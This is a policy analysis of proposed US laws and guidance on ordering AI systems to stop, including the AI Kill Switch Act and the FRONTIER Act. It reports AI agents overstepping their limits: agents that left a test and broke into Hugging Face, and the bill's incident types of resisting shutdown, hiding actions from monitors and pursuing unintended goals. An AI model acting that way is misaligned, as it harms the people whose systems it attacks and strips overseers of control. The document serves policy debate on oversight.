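Congress has passed no general law on stopping AI systems. An executive order of June 2026 recognised the risks of advanced models and agents, but according to Perez it doesn't identify who may order a halt, and it expressly avoids creating a licensing requirement. Its firmest provision directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, but prosecution comes too late to stop an agent.

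The government has therefore relied on other means. In June, it used an export-control order to make Anthropic bar foreign users from two models. That month it also asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6, and OpenAI complied under protest. Perez traces the government's influence over OpenAI to voluntary agreements that began in 2024. In September, the heads of six technology companies signed an accord with President Trump. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes the accord as largely a set of voluntary measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety.

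Both companies did what the government wanted in June, so the government can evidently get a stop without a special law. But a company can refuse a voluntary request, and if the government instead issues an order whose legal basis is secret, the company can't easily challenge it and nobody knows in advance how far it may go. A statute could improve on this even without giving the government more power than it already uses.

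### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Under the bill, the government could order a company to stop a system, and the company would have to comply. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the government would get no direct access to developers' servers.

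The bill covers a system only if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. The company must also offer the system to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Companies that meet these tests would have to maintain the technical ability to:

- stop the model from running
- end users' access to it
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use
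- shut the system down

The Department of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules within 90 days of the bill becoming law. It would have to consider milder measures, such as throttling a model, disabling one capability or moving a service to a backup system. It would also have to consider whether a measure might disrupt critical infrastructure.

After consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, the homeland security secretary could order a company to act if a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

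1. Someone or something interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
2. The system does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage.
3. The system hides a capability, an intention or an action from a monitor or shutdown mechanism.
4. People lose control of the system, for example because it pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

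These set very different thresholds. The second requires a disaster, but the fourth might cover an agent that bypassed a paywall to finish its research. The bill requires the resulting order to be proportionate to the incident, so a minor case shouldn't lead to a full shutdown.

A more serious weakness is that the secretary must first find that an incident has already occurred. If officials learned that a model could probably escape its sandbox but hadn't yet done so, they couldn't issue an order. The third kind of incident reduces this problem, since a system may be caught hiding its actions before it does any damage.

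A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and monitoring data, notify users where practicable and confirm that it had complied. Officials would then check its compliance through an audit, inspection or other review. If the company asked the secretary to reconsider and got no decision within five days, the request would count as refused. The company would also have 60 days from the order to seek review in a federal appeals court.

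The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions for restarting the system. Perez found this gap, among others, in existing law. A company could fix the problem and still not know what it had to prove before its customers could return.

Ordinary violations would cost up to $2 million a day, and defying an emergency order up to $20 million. A company at the $500 million threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from its system. The larger penalty is nearly fifteen times that amount, but it would be much less of a threat to the largest developers.

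The bill also makes a generous exception for technical defects that a company corrects within 30 days of discovering them. If a stop failed in a real emergency because of a bug nobody had noticed, the company might pay nothing. The exception would be easier to defend if the bill required companies to run regular drills, but it doesn't.

### Whether the bill would have worked in July

The Hugging Face attack gave the bill much of its momentum, but the bill might not have covered the attack. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that a covered incident must happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and that the attack began in a test. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so a lawyer could argue that agents on the open internet were no longer being red-teamed. But the bill doesn't define "other structured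 testing". Most of the agents also ran on a model that OpenAI hadn't released, and the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others.

The reporting deadline wouldn't have helped much either. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on 20 July, so its report would have been due by 4 August. It shut down the last use of the research model on 29 July, before that deadline.

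The required stops also act mainly on the model and people's access to it. The bill doesn't require anyone to revoke an agent's bank credential, clear its queues or deal with payments already sent, and the payments company is far too small to be covered. Rep. Ted Lieu acknowledged, in remarks published by his office, that the bill as written wouldn't affect models that people can download and run themselves. He called those models "a difficult problem".

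The bill would still be useful in the case it fits best, when a widely sold model starts to misbehave in ordinary use. According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill was in the House Homeland Security Committee at the end of November 2026. Lieu wanted a vote before the new Congress begins in January.

### Other bills in Congress

Several other bills approach the problem differently:

| Bill | Main requirement | Who could order a stop | Progress |
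|---|---|---|---|
| AI Emergency Button Act (Senate) | A kill switch in advanced models sold in the US | The developer | One senator blocked a fast-track attempt on 16 September |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Federal standards for finding and controlling agents | Nobody, beyond existing powers | Introduced in the House in September |
| FRONTIER Act | Audits, safety assessments and incident reports | The commerce secretary | Introduced in the House in July |

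Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, asked the Senate to advance his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, a procedure that any one senator can block. Rand Paul, also a Republican, blocked the request, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). The Senate therefore never voted on the kill switch itself. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* reports that Tom Kean, a House Republican, introduced a bill with the same name eight days later.

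The Stop Rogue AI Act addresses the problem that a company can't stop an agent it doesn't know about. In *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer argues that most organisations have no reliable way to tell how many unauthorised agents are running on their systems, who built them or what they can reach. Under the bill, NIST would write guidance on how to track agents, verify their builders and monitor their actions. This could provide the register of agents that broadcasts, drills and careful restarts need, though it wouldn't give anyone new authority.

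The FRONTIER Act, from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would give the government a stronger power. It could issue an emergency order suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use if it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). A company that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

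Unlike the Kill Switch Act's order, this one could cover an unreleased model and be issued before harm occurs. But its threshold is much higher than some of those in the Kill Switch Act. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July accessed five datasets and some private code, which would be hard to call a catastrophe. The Kill Switch Act might have missed that attack because of where it began, and the FRONTIER Act might have missed it because it did too little damage. A better law would combine the FRONTIER Act's coverage of internal use with a lower threshold for a short pause.

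Crowell & Moring mentions two other bills, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, that would let people take legal action against developers and operators over hacking by their agents. This would partly answer Vermeer's concern that a company with no liability may never find it rational to shut down a data centre. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would go much further by prohibiting the release of "superintelligence". One of its criteria for superintelligence is the ability to keep operating when a human tries to shut the system down.

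None of these ideas has clear majority support yet. AP reported in early December that lawmakers still hadn't agreed on which proposals could go into a final law, although the Democrats will control both houses from January and some Republicans share their concerns. Trump has opposed anything that might hold the industry back.

### California

Two years earlier, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", covering the training of a model and every copy and derivative that the developer controlled. Developers would also have had to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by size, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings.

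The following year he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents but doesn't require a shutdown capability. The law fits Perez's general description of US state AI laws, which is that they require reporting, assessment or disclosure but don't give anyone the power to interrupt a system. The Kill Switch Act revives the idea of a required shutdown capability, this time nationally, and adds a government power to order a shutdown.

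Federal legislation could also limit what California does next. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast. In November, Trahan proposed keeping state laws that offer more protection. Lieu also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. Letting states go further seems sensible while the federal minimum contains no duty to stop.

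### Official guidance

Governments have issued advice more quickly than they have passed laws. In May 2026, ASD's ACSC and its five partner agencies, from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, recommended that organisations use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never give them broad or unrestricted access to sensitive data or critical systems. They also advised organisations to consider first whether a simpler tool would do, or whether they could drop the task.

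Taken literally, this advice rules out an agent that can send €40,000 to a new bank account. Following it would prevent more harm than any stop button, because a company doesn't need to recall a payment its agent couldn't make. But current practice already conflicts with the advice. The agencies observe that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, and companies that already use agents there are unlikely to remove them because of a recommendation.

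The agencies also want organisations to manage agents within their existing cyber security arrangements, which already cover access, monitoring and incident response. The staff who can disable a stolen employee account outside working hours could then do the same for an agent. However, the agencies warn that rules designed for people don't always work for agents.

This guidance is voluntary, like NIST's October practices. A court might eventually use either to judge whether a company took reasonable care, but neither gives officials the power to order a stop.

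### Who should have the authority

The dispute in Congress is mostly about whether the company or the government should control the switch. Courts and infrastructure providers, such as cloud companies, can also stop an agent, and each of the four has different strengths:

| Who decides | Speed | Knowledge | Likely abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | Seconds, once it decides | Its own logs and staff | Keeping a profitable system running |
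| A regulator | Hours, if it already knows of the danger | Mostly what companies report | Orders that are too broad or political |
| A court | Often days or longer | Evidence from both sides | Lawsuits meant to damage a rival |
| An infrastructure provider | Minutes | Accounts and traffic, but rarely the agent's purpose | Cutting off competitors or innocent customers |

Kennedy wants the company to decide, and argues in FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'* (2026) against putting "any government in charge of the kill switch". The company can usually act fastest and understands its system best. The June withdrawal shows what can go wrong when a government acts on evidence it won't disclose.

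A company needs the authority to stop its own agents, but that isn't enough. His proposal assumes that the company will use the switch. OpenAI had full control of its tests on 7 July and restarted them, four days before its agents broke into Hugging Face. As far as anyone knows, it wasn't acting in bad faith, but nobody outside the company could object. Senator Elizabeth Warren made a similar argument to AP, saying that Nvidia's chief executive has shown that technology companies can't reliably police themselves.

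A regulator can overrule a company that won't act, but its main problem is that it gets most of its information from that company. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute told AP that more powerful models are harder to oversee and that their behaviour is getting harder to understand. Her institute supports mandatory audits of all developers of the most advanced models. Without audits or a similar check, a regulator would have to either trust the company or act on a guess.

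The Kill Switch Act contains some protection against abuse. An order must be proportionate, the secretary must report the reasons for it to Congress, and a court can review the order. The Act probably wouldn't have authorised the June order, because a demonstrated way around a model's safeguards isn't one of the four kinds of incident it covers. But it wouldn't stop a future government from using export controls again. It also exempts the non-public information that companies submit from freedom-of-information requests, so outsiders might still be unable to tell whether an order was justified.

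Courts are too slow to be the first to stop an agent that acts every two seconds. They are better at deciding whether a stop should continue, because each side can challenge the other's evidence. They can also halt a system whose harm builds up over months, such as one that wrongly refuses people benefits.

An infrastructure provider is most useful for stopping an agent when the company can't or won't respond. Perez proposes giving public authorities emergency power to order providers to stop an agent, and creating a legal duty to maintain the ability to halt an agentic system at every site where someone can do so. Having authorities decide is better than leaving the decision to the provider, which can see that an account is sending unusual traffic but may not know whether the account belongs to a criminal or a hospital.

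Letting several bodies stop an AI system makes it less likely that all of them will miss a danger, but more likely that at least one will stop a harmless system. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of four bodies misses 30% of dangerous systems and stops 1% of harmless ones. If their errors are independent, all four will miss a dangerous system about 0.8% of the time (0.3⁴), and at least one will stop a harmless system about 4% of the time (1 − 0.99⁴).

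That tradeoff would be worthwhile for brief pauses. But the errors wouldn't really be independent, because all four bodies would often rely on the same company's records. If the company missed or concealed the problem, the others would probably miss it too. Perez's third proposal, an enforceable right for regulators and independent evaluators to see the evidence, therefore matters as much as the powers to order a stop.

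The most workable arrangement would require the company to act first and let a regulator order a short stop if it doesn't. The regulator could direct infrastructure providers to enforce the order but would need a court's approval to extend it. The regulator could then act on incomplete evidence without being able to keep a product off the market indefinitely.

### Objections to a mandatory kill switch

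Paul objected in the Senate that an open-ended requirement could reach ordinary software throughout the economy. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into programs that analyse prescriptions. The Kill Switch Act largely avoids this by covering only very large systems, though the government would update the definitions of those systems every year and could widen them. In any case, a prescription program that gives dangerous advice should probably have a way to be turned off.

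He also proposed that a bipartisan committee study the technology first. Kennedy replied that another study could delay action further. Both have a point, but Congress could require companies to maintain and test a shutdown mechanism now while it studies who else should be able to order a shutdown.

Businesses worry more about disruption. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that if a model suddenly became unavailable, the work that depends on it could stop, and that using a shutdown switch too readily could cause economic harm. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security thinks smaller companies are most exposed because they are more likely to depend on the same few models.

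The usual answer is a backup, and the Kill Switch Act lists moving services to another system as one possible measure. But the same backup could keep a dangerous agent running after its model has stopped. A company should therefore decide in advance which services may switch automatically. A hospital's patient-triage system might need to switch automatically, while the payments company's agents could wait for a person.

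Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point objects that AI runs on phones, laptops and networks everywhere, so someone would have to find all of it before shutting it down. This is a strong argument against relying on a universal switch, but a much weaker one against requiring a company to be able to stop the systems it hosts. Guccione doesn't think a kill switch would make AI secure, but he thinks it would set a minimum that developers have to meet in an emergency.

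Technology leaders also disagree. According to FOX 13 Seattle, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has endorsed switches under human control, while its co-founder Bill Gates thinks a switch is "not enough" and prefers continuous automated monitoring. A law could require both a switch and monitoring, since OpenAI's staff received an alert in June and still let the test run.
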